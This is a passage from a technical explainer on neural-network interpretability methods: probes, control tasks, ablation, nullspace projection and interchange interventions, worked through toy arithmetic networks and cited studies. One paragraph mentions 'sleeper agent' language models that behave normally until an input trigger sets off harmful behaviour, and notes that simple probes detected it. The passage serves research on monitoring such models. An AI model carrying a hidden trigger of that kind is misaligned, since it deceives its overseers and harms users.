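Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success is its own work. A control task has the same inputs and the same possible labels as the real one, but each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Run" might always count as an adjective. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can do well only by memorising the label for each word. The measure is

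selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, probes with almost identical accuracy turned out to be very different:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer made the MLP far more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

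The large MLP also mislabelled words like "Systems" in company names as plural proper nouns more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected "proper noun" and "ends like a plural" separately and combined them itself, which would mean the probe constructed the property it reported.

Selectivity also helps distinguish the untrained network from the trained one. Linear probes had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained layers relied more on word identity, while those on the trained layer had to use something learned in training.

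For numerical quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with a score based on the ratio of errors, 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task). The paper creates the control task by randomly shuffling the target values among the inputs, and averages the control error over ten shuffles. A score of 0 means the probe does no better on the real values than on shuffled ones, and 1 means it makes no errors on the real task.

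*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a hidden state cannot encode random labels. The paper tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. By selectivity it looked like the worst probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. A control label depends only on the word, so any hidden state that identifies the word already determines the label. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect how well the network preserves word identity, so it is a reason to doubt a probe's result but does not disprove it.

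### Six successes that a control overturned

Control tasks can still change a conclusion completely. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 word tasks, such as giving a country's capital or an object's usual colour. MLP probes predicted the answer from the hidden states, and a prediction counted as a hit if the right answer was among the probe's ten most likely tokens. A probe counted as successful only if its hit rate was at least 0.10 and exceeded its control's by at least 0.05.

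On the colour task, the probes had hit rates between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models. But the control probes, which Nadaf trained on the same hidden states with the colours randomly reassigned, did at least as well on every model, so all six results failed the test. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the hit rate was 0.824 on the real task and 0.882 on the control. The control probes did so well because the task has only about eight colours, so a probe with ten guesses can be right nearly every time without using any information about the object.

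Other results held up when compared with a control. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.912 and its control scored 0.346, so the probe's score reflected something specific to each word.

### When a standard control does not fit

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that control tasks do not apply to their experiment. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to recover how often a given letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". No word appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising each word's count would not help a probe on the test set. Probes on most layers were still more than 80% accurate.

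Datta and colleagues are right about memorisation, as Hewitt and Liang's own analysis shows: on words missing from the training set, a probe can match control labels only by chance. Datta and colleagues also credit Hewitt and Liang with accepting such splits as a valid remedy, but that paper only mentions "careful task design" in earlier work. Nadaf's probes were also tested on objects they had not seen in training, yet the colour shortcut survived because chance was so high. Separating the words therefore rules out memorisation, but not shortcuts that carry over to new words.

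Datta and colleagues removed one such shortcut by sampling equal numbers of words for each count. Word length could be another. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that recovered only length would probably beat chance. Training a probe on word length alone would show how much of the accuracy length can explain. Testing with randomly assigned labels would not reveal this shortcut.

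A better control targets the suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) collected hidden states from models that were writing out their reasoning. Their probes predicted whether copying a given state into a run that answers immediately would lead to the right answer. Earlier states led to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how far the reasoning had got. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate intact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an average AUC-ROC of 0.836 on the real labels and 0.552 on the shuffled ones (0.5 is chance), so position accounted for little of the result.

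The same control works for a sum a + b. Shuffling the sums among inputs that share the same a tests whether the probe recovers only a. If it does, its R² will be about 0.5 on both the real and the shuffled sums.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Selectivity depends on the probe's settings, as the two MLPs in the table show. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose a measure that depends much less on these settings. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the hidden states, a short message is enough.

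In the version that is easier to implement, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states),

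where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels. For sums from 2 to 20 there are 19 possible labels, so the first ones cost about 4.2 bits each. If the sum lies along one direction, the probe learns the rule from a few examples, and later labels cost very little. If the probe has to memorise each pair of a and b, every new pair is expensive.

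Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure. At ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), but the control labels needed 302,000 bits and the real labels only 173,000. At the next layer, the real task had an accuracy of 97.5% and needed 96,000 bits, while the control task had an accuracy of 91.9% and needed 515,000. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave consistent results. Description-length probes are still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

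Description length still needs to be compared with an input baseline, however. A probe can learn a + b just as easily from the raw numbers a and b, so a short code for the sum at a hidden layer is not evidence that the network added them.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows that one kind of readout, trained on a certain amount of data, could not recover the quantity at one site. This can be enough to reject a precise claim. For example, an R² of 0.31 refutes the hypothesis that B's two units hold a + b along some direction, because if they did, the probe's R² would have been 1. A failed probe does not show that the quantity is absent in every form, and Barez and colleagues list drawing that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing.

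A readout may fail because it is too simple. Nadaf also used the logit lens, which needs no training because it applies a model's own output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. In ten combinations of model and task, the logit lens failed to find the answer, even though adding a suitable direction to the hidden state made the model give that answer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten. No readout that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five, which may mean that the model forms the answer only after the intervention, or that the readouts were still of the wrong kind.

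A more flexible readout can also fail where a simpler one succeeds. For capitals in the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens had a hit rate of 0.933 and the MLP probe had 0.000. This is probably because Nadaf held out whole countries for testing, so the probe had to produce capitals that had never been correct answers during its training.

Probe accuracy also depends on which token is probed. In Qwen2.5-3B, Datta and colleagues' probes recovered the letter count with over 80% accuracy at the last token of the word, but less accurately at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Someone who probed only the end of the prompt would have underestimated what the model encodes.

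Running the same procedure, with the same amount of data, on a network built to hold the quantity, such as network A, can show whether the probe is at fault. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the network under test is not evidence about whether that network holds the quantity.

### Encoded but unused

Suppose someone adds to network B a third hidden unit that computes a + b, but gives it a weight of zero in the last step. The unit tracks the sum perfectly over the whole range, so a linear probe finds it and beats any control task. Yet the unit has no effect on the output. No measurement that only compares activations with a quantity can distinguish this unit from the one in network A.

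Barez and colleagues note that a trained network's hidden state may similarly hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. They also warn that a probe may have detected a property that only correlates with the intended one, as word frequency does with part of speech. In that case, even the claim that the hidden state encodes the intended property is wrong.

In the letter-counting experiment, the models encoded the correct count at the probed sites but mostly failed to turn it into correct answers. With the correct counts spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, their answers were right about as often as random guessing, and some models answered "1" to almost everything. The probes could still recover the correct count, including on inputs where the model's answer was wrong.

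Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a probe can detect a behaviour without reading the quantity that causes it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the input sets off harmful behaviour. Simple linear probes detected the triggered behaviour with an AUC-ROC above 0.99.

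A claim about how the network computes its answer requires evidence from changing the activations, in addition to evidence from probes. Probes can also help with these experiments. After removing a direction from the hidden state, a researcher can train a new probe to check whether the quantity is gone.

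## Examining how the output depends on the unit

A single intervention can show that the spare a + b unit in network B is disconnected from the output, because setting the unit to another value leaves the output exactly the same. A probe can't show this. Researchers mainly use two interventions, a sweep, which sets the unit to a series of chosen values, and an ablation, which removes its contribution. Both are simple to run, but their results are easy to over-interpret.

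### Sweeping a unit through its values

In a sweep, the researcher runs the network on one input, sets the unit's activation to a series of values, and recomputes the later layers for each value, keeping the rest of the unit's layer unchanged. The outputs form a response curve, which the hypothesis has to predict. The table gives the outputs of the two toy networks on two inputs (a, b, c) when the unit's activation goes up or down by 1 or 2.

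| Unit and input | −2 | −1 | Unchanged | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's unit s, on (2, 3, 4) | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| B's unit ac, on (2, 3, 4) | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| A's unit s, on (4, 1, −2) | −6 | −8 | −10 | −12 | −14 |
| B's unit ac, on (4, 1, −2) | −12 | −11 | −10 | −9 | −8 |

All four curves are straight lines. Raising s by 1 raises A's answer by c, so the slope is 4 on the first input and −2 on the second. Raising ac by 1 raises B's answer by 1 whatever c is. Both slopes are 1 when c = 1, so the sweep has to cover several values of c to show the difference.

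The slope alone cannot distinguish a unit that holds the sum a + b from one that holds only a, with b added later, because raising either unit by 1 raises the answer by c. It is therefore better to compare the outputs themselves with the prediction, not only the changes. On (2, 3, 4), setting the unit to 6 must give 6 × 4 = 24 if it holds the sum, but (6 + 3) × 4 = 36 if it holds a. If the unit stores the sum s as αs + β, the researcher represents a sum of 6 by setting the unit to 6α + β. The earlier fit has already fixed α and β, so the predicted curve has no adjustable constants.

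Sweeps of language models have usually tested less precise predictions. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", then fixed the neuron at a range of values. This changed the decade that the model predicted for all three works tested. The output therefore depends on the neuron, but because they did not predict which activation should produce which decade, the result does not establish that the neuron encodes the date on a particular scale.

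A sweep can also affect quantities that it should leave alone. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) changed activations along single directions and shifted the numbers that models gave for properties such as a person's birth year. The side effects on other numerical properties were often large, which suggests that some of these directions encode something like "large number" in general. The side effects were smaller, relative to the main effect, in the largest model. To check for this in network A, one could add a second output that depends only on c and test whether it stays constant while s varies.

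### When a good probe finds a direction that does nothing

A response curve can be flat even when the network uses the quantity, because the probe may have picked the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes for birth year on 8,000 prompts to Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value for a person born in another decade, and compared the model's predicted decade with that person's. With ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, the error fell to 7.1. A direction trained to produce the right output gave an error of 6.4.

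The reason lies in how the probe sets its weights. If one splits the activations into uncorrelated directions of variation, the probe's weight on each direction is

w = C / (V + λ/n),

where C is the direction's covariance with the quantity, V is the variance along the direction, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary least squares. Suppose that the network uses a direction with V = 4 and C = 1, and ignores one that barely varies, with V = 0.0001 and C = 0.001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With λ/n = 0.1 they become 0.24 and 0.01.

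Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably catch this problem. It did for Llama, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on held-out data. But in a small transformer for which Emneby and colleagues could calculate the correct output after every intervention, the ordinary probe predicted held-out values about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, yet changing the activations along its direction had almost no effect. They recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing the one whose direction changes the output in the way closest to what was predicted. The final test then needs inputs that weren't used to choose the penalty. Even the best ridge direction gave only partial control. The theory explains why ordinary probes fail but doesn't guarantee that ridge probes will succeed.

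### Outgoing weights, gradients and indirect effects

A unit's outgoing weights determine how strongly it feeds each unit in the next layer. In network B, these weights fully describe how the output depends on the hidden units ac and bc, because the last step adds them with weights of 1. In network A, the effect of s depends on c, so no fixed weight describes it. A unit's gradient, written ∂y/∂s for s, describes its effect on the output in both networks. It is the slope of the response curve at the current activation, and for s in network A it equals c.

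A gradient only describes small changes. If the output is s − 16 when s is above 16 and zero otherwise, the gradient at s = 5 is zero, yet setting s to 20 changes the output from 0 to 4. Sweeping s over its full range would reveal this dependence.

In a transformer, a neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by its activation. Multiplying this vector by the model's output weights gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of each possible next token. The vector also changes what later layers compute, which affects the scores indirectly. The direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a unit u feeds the output with a weight of 3, and a later unit v copies u and feeds the output with a weight of −1. When u = 5, the output is 15 − 5 = 10. Setting u to zero removes a direct contribution of 15, but v also drops to zero, so the output falls by only 10.

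Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that direct effects can be a poor guide to a neuron's role. In four language models, they listed neurons and other directions whose outgoing weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", then measured how much each one helped the model judge statements correctly. One or two neurons per model accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect. Many of the others had no measurable effect or made the correct answer less likely, even though their meaning seemed clear from their weights.

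Direct and indirect effects can also test whether the graph for network A is right to have no arrow from a to y. Changing a from 2 to 4 on the input (2, 3, 4) raises the answer from 20 to 28. If the graph is right, the answer must stay at 20 when the researcher also fixes s at 5. Any remaining change would measure the effect of a through a route that bypasses the sum.

### Contributions instead of activations

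A unit can be highly active on an input but have little effect on the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses each unit's contribution, which combines how strongly the input drives the unit with how strongly the unit drives the output. The simplest version multiplies the activation by the gradient. In network B, with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 4, this gives 8 for one unit and 12 for the other, which add up to the output of 20. In network A, it gives 5 × 4 = 20 for s and 4 × 5 = 20 for c, a total of 40, which is twice the output.

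Integrated Gradients corrects the total by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input. As s and c both grow from zero, the gradient for s grows from 0 to 4 and averages 2, so the contribution of s is 5 × 2 = 10. The contribution of c is also 10, for a total of 20. But fixing s at zero would lower the output by the full 20. A unit's contribution is its share of the output, and when units multiply each other, that share differs from the effect of removing the unit.

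Melander and colleagues' method, CODEC, computes these contributions for every input and then trains a sparse autoencoder on them to find groups of units that act together. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images. At every layer, fewer channels (sets of units that detect the same feature across the image) had large contributions than had large activations. Contributions can be negative, although the activations never are, so a very active channel can count against the predicted class.

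They also tested the groups by ablation. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. With groups found from activations, more channels had to be removed for the same effect. Removing the groups had weaker effects in a vision transformer, and in the deeper half of that network, removing activation-based groups reduced accuracy more on other classes than on the intended one. The results support using contributions to choose which units to test, but an intervention is still needed to confirm each choice. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far only measured how long the calculation takes.

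### Zero, mean and resampled values

Ablation has to replace the unit's activation with something, and the choice affects the result. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation to its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation to its value on a randomly chosen input. If a and b range from 1 to 9 in network A, the average sum is 10, and the three methods give these outputs:

| Replacement for s | Output on (2, 3, 4), normally 20 | Output on (4, 6, 4), normally 40 |
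|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Resampled from (5, 7, 3), 12 | 48 | 48 |

Mean ablation has no effect on (4, 6, 4) because the sum there is already average, even though A's answer depends entirely on s. Over all 81 pairs of a and b with c = 4, the same unit in the same network gives a root-mean-square error of about 43 under zero ablation, 15 under mean ablation and 21 under resampling.

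Zero is not inherently a neutral value for the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. If network A stored s − 10 in the unit and added the 10 back in the last step, it would give the same answers, but zero ablation would produce an error of 15 instead of 43. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance. For network A, with squared error and c independent of the sum, that constant is the mean.

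Whether zero or mean ablation is milder varies between networks. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. This may be because units in these classifiers are often inactive anyway. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive for transformers, where it can push later components into states they don't normally encounter.

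Ahmad and colleagues place all these methods on a single scale. They use pairs of true and false statements with otherwise identical wording. If a neuron has the activation u on one statement and u′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint, then setting the neuron to v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (u − u′).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it its value on the opposite statement. If u = 6 on a true statement and u′ = 2 on its opposite, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which moves the neuron twice as far from the midpoint towards "false" as a real false statement would. If u = 5.5 and u′ = 4.5, zero ablation is a dose of −10. Zero ablation may therefore insert a strong opposite signal instead of just removing the original one, and the strength of that signal varies between inputs.

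### Backups and counterweights

A network may also hold the same quantity twice. Suppose that network A has two units, s₁ and s₂, that both compute a + b, and that its last step multiplies the larger of the two by c. Setting either unit to zero changes nothing, because the last step uses the other, while setting both to zero reduces the output to zero. Someone who ablates units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Sweeping one unit's value does reveal an effect, but only when the value rises above the other unit's. On (2, 3, 4), raising s₁ from 5 to 6 changes the output from 20 to 24, but lowering it to 4 leaves the output at 20.

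*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads (separately operating parts of the attention layers) that help GPT-2 small continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57 on average. Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

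While the main heads are present, a completely inactive backup head can look identical to an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect can always distinguish the two. They instead measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, to find heads whose effect grows. This method separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC-ROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

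This kind of compensation, called self-repair, also occurs between layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied transformers for tabular data and found that a prediction sometimes got much worse immediately after an ablated layer, then recovered in later layers. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, however, predictions typically did not recover when an early layer was ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that language model layers also correct one another in ordinary runs, several times on nearly every token.

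Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair is a counterweight that was active all along, like the unit v in the example above, whose negative contribution disappears when u does. To test this, they changed the strength of the main true/false signal in steps and measured how much each later unit r contributed to the right answer. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. They found approximately straight lines,

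E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the unit's contribution, "own" is the part that does not depend on the main signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative γ. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

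The evidence for the straight lines comes mainly from one true/false task, though seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2 small's name task followed the same pattern. Gong and colleagues still describe the backup heads in that task as dormant. Whichever account is right, a unit can contribute a lot even when ablating it has little effect.

### Do the most selective units matter?

Probes tend to favour selective units, those whose activation differs most between one class and the rest. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether image classifiers rely on these units. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and average activity. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

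Probes did well both on units that responded most to the class and on units that responded most to everything else, but removing the latter had no effect on recognising the class. In all four networks tested, the largest losses came from removing units that were both selective and highly active. Removing one such group in AlexNet lowered the rank of the correct class by nearly 300 places out of 1,000 for bookcases, while for the junco, a bird, removing any group lowered it by no more than 60.

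Hayne and colleagues conclude that selectivity alone is a weak guide to what the network uses. But zero ablation probably exaggerates the role of activity. Setting a unit to zero hardly changes it if it is already almost inactive on pictures of bookcases, so the test can't show whether its low activation helps the network recognise them. Replacing its activation with the average would be a fairer test of units that respond mainly to other classes.

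Gurnee and Tegmark also set the neuron from their date experiment to zero (a zero ablation) and looked for the text where Llama-2-7B's predictions worsened most. Only two of the top ten cases involved a digit of a year. Most of the others involved the title of a song or album, or a person's name. The neuron affects predicted dates, but "date neuron" looks like an incomplete description.

### Deleting a direction does not delete the quantity

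To test whether a network needs a quantity, researchers often train a probe, delete the probe's direction and measure the loss of accuracy. With the direction scaled to length 1 and written ŵ, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the altered hidden states to check whether the alteration had removed the quantity. The experiments used five kinds of small network, including transformers and Mamba models, which carry a running state along the sequence instead of using attention. Each network had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), how many brackets were open, or the result of a series of reorderings of three objects.

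Across 60 trained networks, 58 of the new probes came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy. In the first layer of the transformer trained on brackets, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. In the last layer of the Mamba model trained on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. The probes for brackets and reorderings use several directions because these tasks have more than two possible answers. Deleting all of these directions at once did not remove the information either.

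Jiang explains this with a network that stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y). The first probe reads the first coordinate, and deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The first probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without loss. Accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it reads the second. Since y is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the network needs it.

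Both patterns occurred in the trained networks. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by almost a third but did not reduce the new probe's accuracy. For parity and reorderings, a single deletion lowered the small networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they did not use the information.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

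If one deletion is too few, one can keep going. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, and Jiang runs it as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the quantity at one layer.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of deletions reaches a limit.
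5. Run the network with all the collected directions deleted at that layer, and measure its accuracy.
6. Repeat the run with the same number of random directions deleted.

Jiang reports the loss as (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance), so a loss of 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The table includes two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which Jiang trained further on the tasks.

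| Network and task | New probe's accuracy after deletion (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small Mamba-2, parity | 0.517 (0.5) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.538 (0.5) | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.635 (0.5) | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, brackets | 0.420 (0.09) | 0.92 | 0.418 |

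For the pretrained Mamba on parity, deleting a single direction reduced performance by 0.02%. The activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so deleting it barely changed the hidden state. Jiang's probe, like Emneby and colleagues' ordinary probes, weighted directions along which the activations hardly vary.

The bracket result for Pythia can only be interpreted alongside the random control, because the procedure deleted 256 of the hidden state's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random already causes a drop of 0.418. For the small networks, Jiang compares bracket results after 32 deletions, when the transformer's result had dropped by 0.83 with the probe's directions and 0.04 with random ones.

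The erasure was incomplete in most of the pretrained networks, with only 4 of 16 reaching chance within the limit. The results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. One small Mamba model gave the opposite result from the rest. After 23 deletions, a new probe was at chance, but the model still tracked parity as well as before. The model evidently did not depend on the parity information that linear probes could read at that layer.

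Jiang also found that a probe can work best in a layer where deleting its direction has little effect on the model. In the pretrained Mamba on brackets, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% in the last layer, where deleting the probe's direction reduced performance by less than 1%. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion reduced it by 46%. A comparison like this requires the probe and the deletion to act on the same vector, but standard software for these models can return slightly different vectors.

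### What complete erasure leaves open

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. Elazar and colleagues (2021) then used it as the removal step in amnesic probing, which removes a property and observes how the model's behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the strategy as four questions. Does the model contain the information? Does the model perform worse without it? Is the drop in performance larger than after removing the same amount of random information? Does putting the information back restore performance? The paper recommends two other removal methods, mean projection and LEACE, because they should remove the target information more precisely.

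Erasure needs to be precise because it can affect other concepts, as Barez and colleagues warn. Network B is an extreme example. The best linear probe for a + b gives B's two units equal weight. Deleting that direction leaves only the difference between the units, c(a − b), which is uncorrelated with a + b when a and b are independent and have the same variance. A linear probe then performs at chance, so the procedure stops after one deletion. But the deleted direction was ac + bc, the network's answer, so the network now outputs zero for every input. The test therefore implies that B depends on a + b, even though B never computes it.

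The random control does not rule this out, because it accounts for how much the researcher deleted but not for what else was stored there. It helps to measure whether other quantities survive the deletion. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) did this for two quantities that language models track as they read: how recently the text changed language and how recently it changed topic. Removing the language plane (a pair of directions) reduced the accuracy of reading the language quantity from 0.897 to 0.426, where chance is 0.333. Removing the topic plane reduced that same accuracy only to 0.888. The test works for quantities that can vary separately, and in network B it would show that the answer had disappeared along with the sum.

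Jiang's erasure procedure uses only linear probes, so a quantity may survive in a non-linear form that they can't detect. Training a non-linear probe after the deletion can reveal some of these cases but can't rule out the rest. Jiang cites Ravfogel and colleagues (2022), who blocked one kind of non-linear readout and found that this did not protect against another.

### Dependence, necessity or neither

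The output depends on a unit if changing the unit changes the output. A quantity is necessary at a layer if the network can't do the task once the quantity is unavailable there. The following table applies this distinction to the hypothesis that a unit holds a + b.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The output follows the predicted curve for several values of c | Dependence in the predicted form, over the range tested |
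| The output changes, but not as predicted | Dependence on the unit, and evidence against the hypothesis |
| The output does not change when one unit is ablated | Neither, since a backup or an unlucky replacement value could explain it |
| Accuracy falls when one direction is deleted, but a new probe recovers the sum | Dependence on that direction |
| Accuracy falls far more than with random deletions, and a new probe is at chance | Necessity of the deleted directions, and of the sum only if nothing else was lost with them |
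| Accuracy does not fall, and a new probe is at chance | Evidence against the necessity of the linearly readable sum at that layer |

A network can use a quantity without needing it. For example, the version of network A with two copies of the sum uses each copy but doesn't need it. The claim that a unit carries an intermediate quantity only requires that the network use the quantity, so a sweep that matches its predicted curve is better evidence for the claim than any ablation. However, the researcher chooses the values in a sweep, and some of them may never occur in the network's normal operation. An interchange intervention takes the replacement value from another input, which at least guarantees that the unit has held that value before.

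## Swapping in the value from another input

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on one input, the base, but gives a chosen unit the activation it has on another input, the donor. The hypothesis about what quantity the unit carries predicts exactly which answer the network should then give. If the pair is well chosen, that answer is wrong for both inputs, so it is hard to explain why the network would give it unless the unit carries the quantity and the later layers use it.

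### The swap step by step

Network A computes y = (a + b)c and holds the sum s = a + b in one hidden unit. Let the base input (a, b, c) be (2, 3, 4) and the donor input be (1, 6, 10).

1. Run the network on the donor and record the unit's activation. The donor's sum is 7.
2. Run the network on the base up to the unit's layer. The unit now holds 5.
3. Replace the 5 with the 7, and leave everything else in the layer alone, including c = 4.
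4. Compute the remaining layers. The output is 7 × 4 = 28.
5. Make the same replacement in the hypothesised algorithm, by setting s to 7 and working out y. This also gives 28, so the swap counts as a success.

Unlike a sweep, a swap does not require the researcher to know how the unit encodes the sum, for example as αs + β, because the unit's activation on the donor already represents a sum of 7.

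Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. For n pairs of a base bᵢ and a donor dᵢ,

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(bᵢ ← dᵢ) = H(bᵢ ← dᵢ)],

where N(b ← d) is the network's output after the swap, H(b ← d) is the output of the hypothesised algorithm after the same swap, and 1[…] is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't.

An IIA score needs a baseline because some swaps should change nothing. When the base and the donor have the same sum, the predicted answer is the base's normal answer, so even a unit with no effect on the output is scored as correct. With a and b drawn at random from 1 to 9, this happens for 7.5% of base-donor pairs. The problem is much bigger for a yes-or-no quantity such as a carry. Two random digits from 0 to 9 produce a carry 45% of the time, so a unit with no effect would score 0.45² + 0.55², or about 50%, when tested for the carry on random base-donor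 pairs.

### Three answers that have to differ

The donor (1, 6, 10) suits the base (2, 3, 4) because it gives three explanations of the unit three different answers.

| If the swapped unit… | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| has no effect | (2 + 3) × 4 | 20 |
| passes on the donor's finished answer | (1 + 6) × 10 | 70 |
| supplies the donor's sum | (1 + 6) × 4 | 28 |

If the donor is (1, 6, 4) instead, its own answer is also 28, so a unit that holds the final answer y would wrongly pass the test for a unit that holds the sum.

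This happens whenever the base and the donor have the same c. Using pairs that differ only in the quantity of interest is normally good practice, but here it hides whether a unit holds the sum or y. If all pairs share one value of c, a unit that holds y scores an IIA of 100% as a carrier of the sum. If c is drawn at random for each input from the ten nonzero integers from −5 to 5, the same unit scores 10%.

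The original donor also separates the other rival hypotheses in the test plan for network A, which predict 16 (a alone), 32 (b alone), 22 (ac) and 68 (bc).

It helps to report how often each of these answers occurs, as well as the IIA. An IIA of 60% doesn't show whether the other 40% of outputs stay at the base's answer or copy the donor's, which affects how to interpret the result.

### Networks built to relay or to recombine

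In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) turned this design into a general test. Global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it, motivated the test. Some researchers look for similar workspaces in AI systems, but a network could have a broadcast channel and use it only to forward finished answers.

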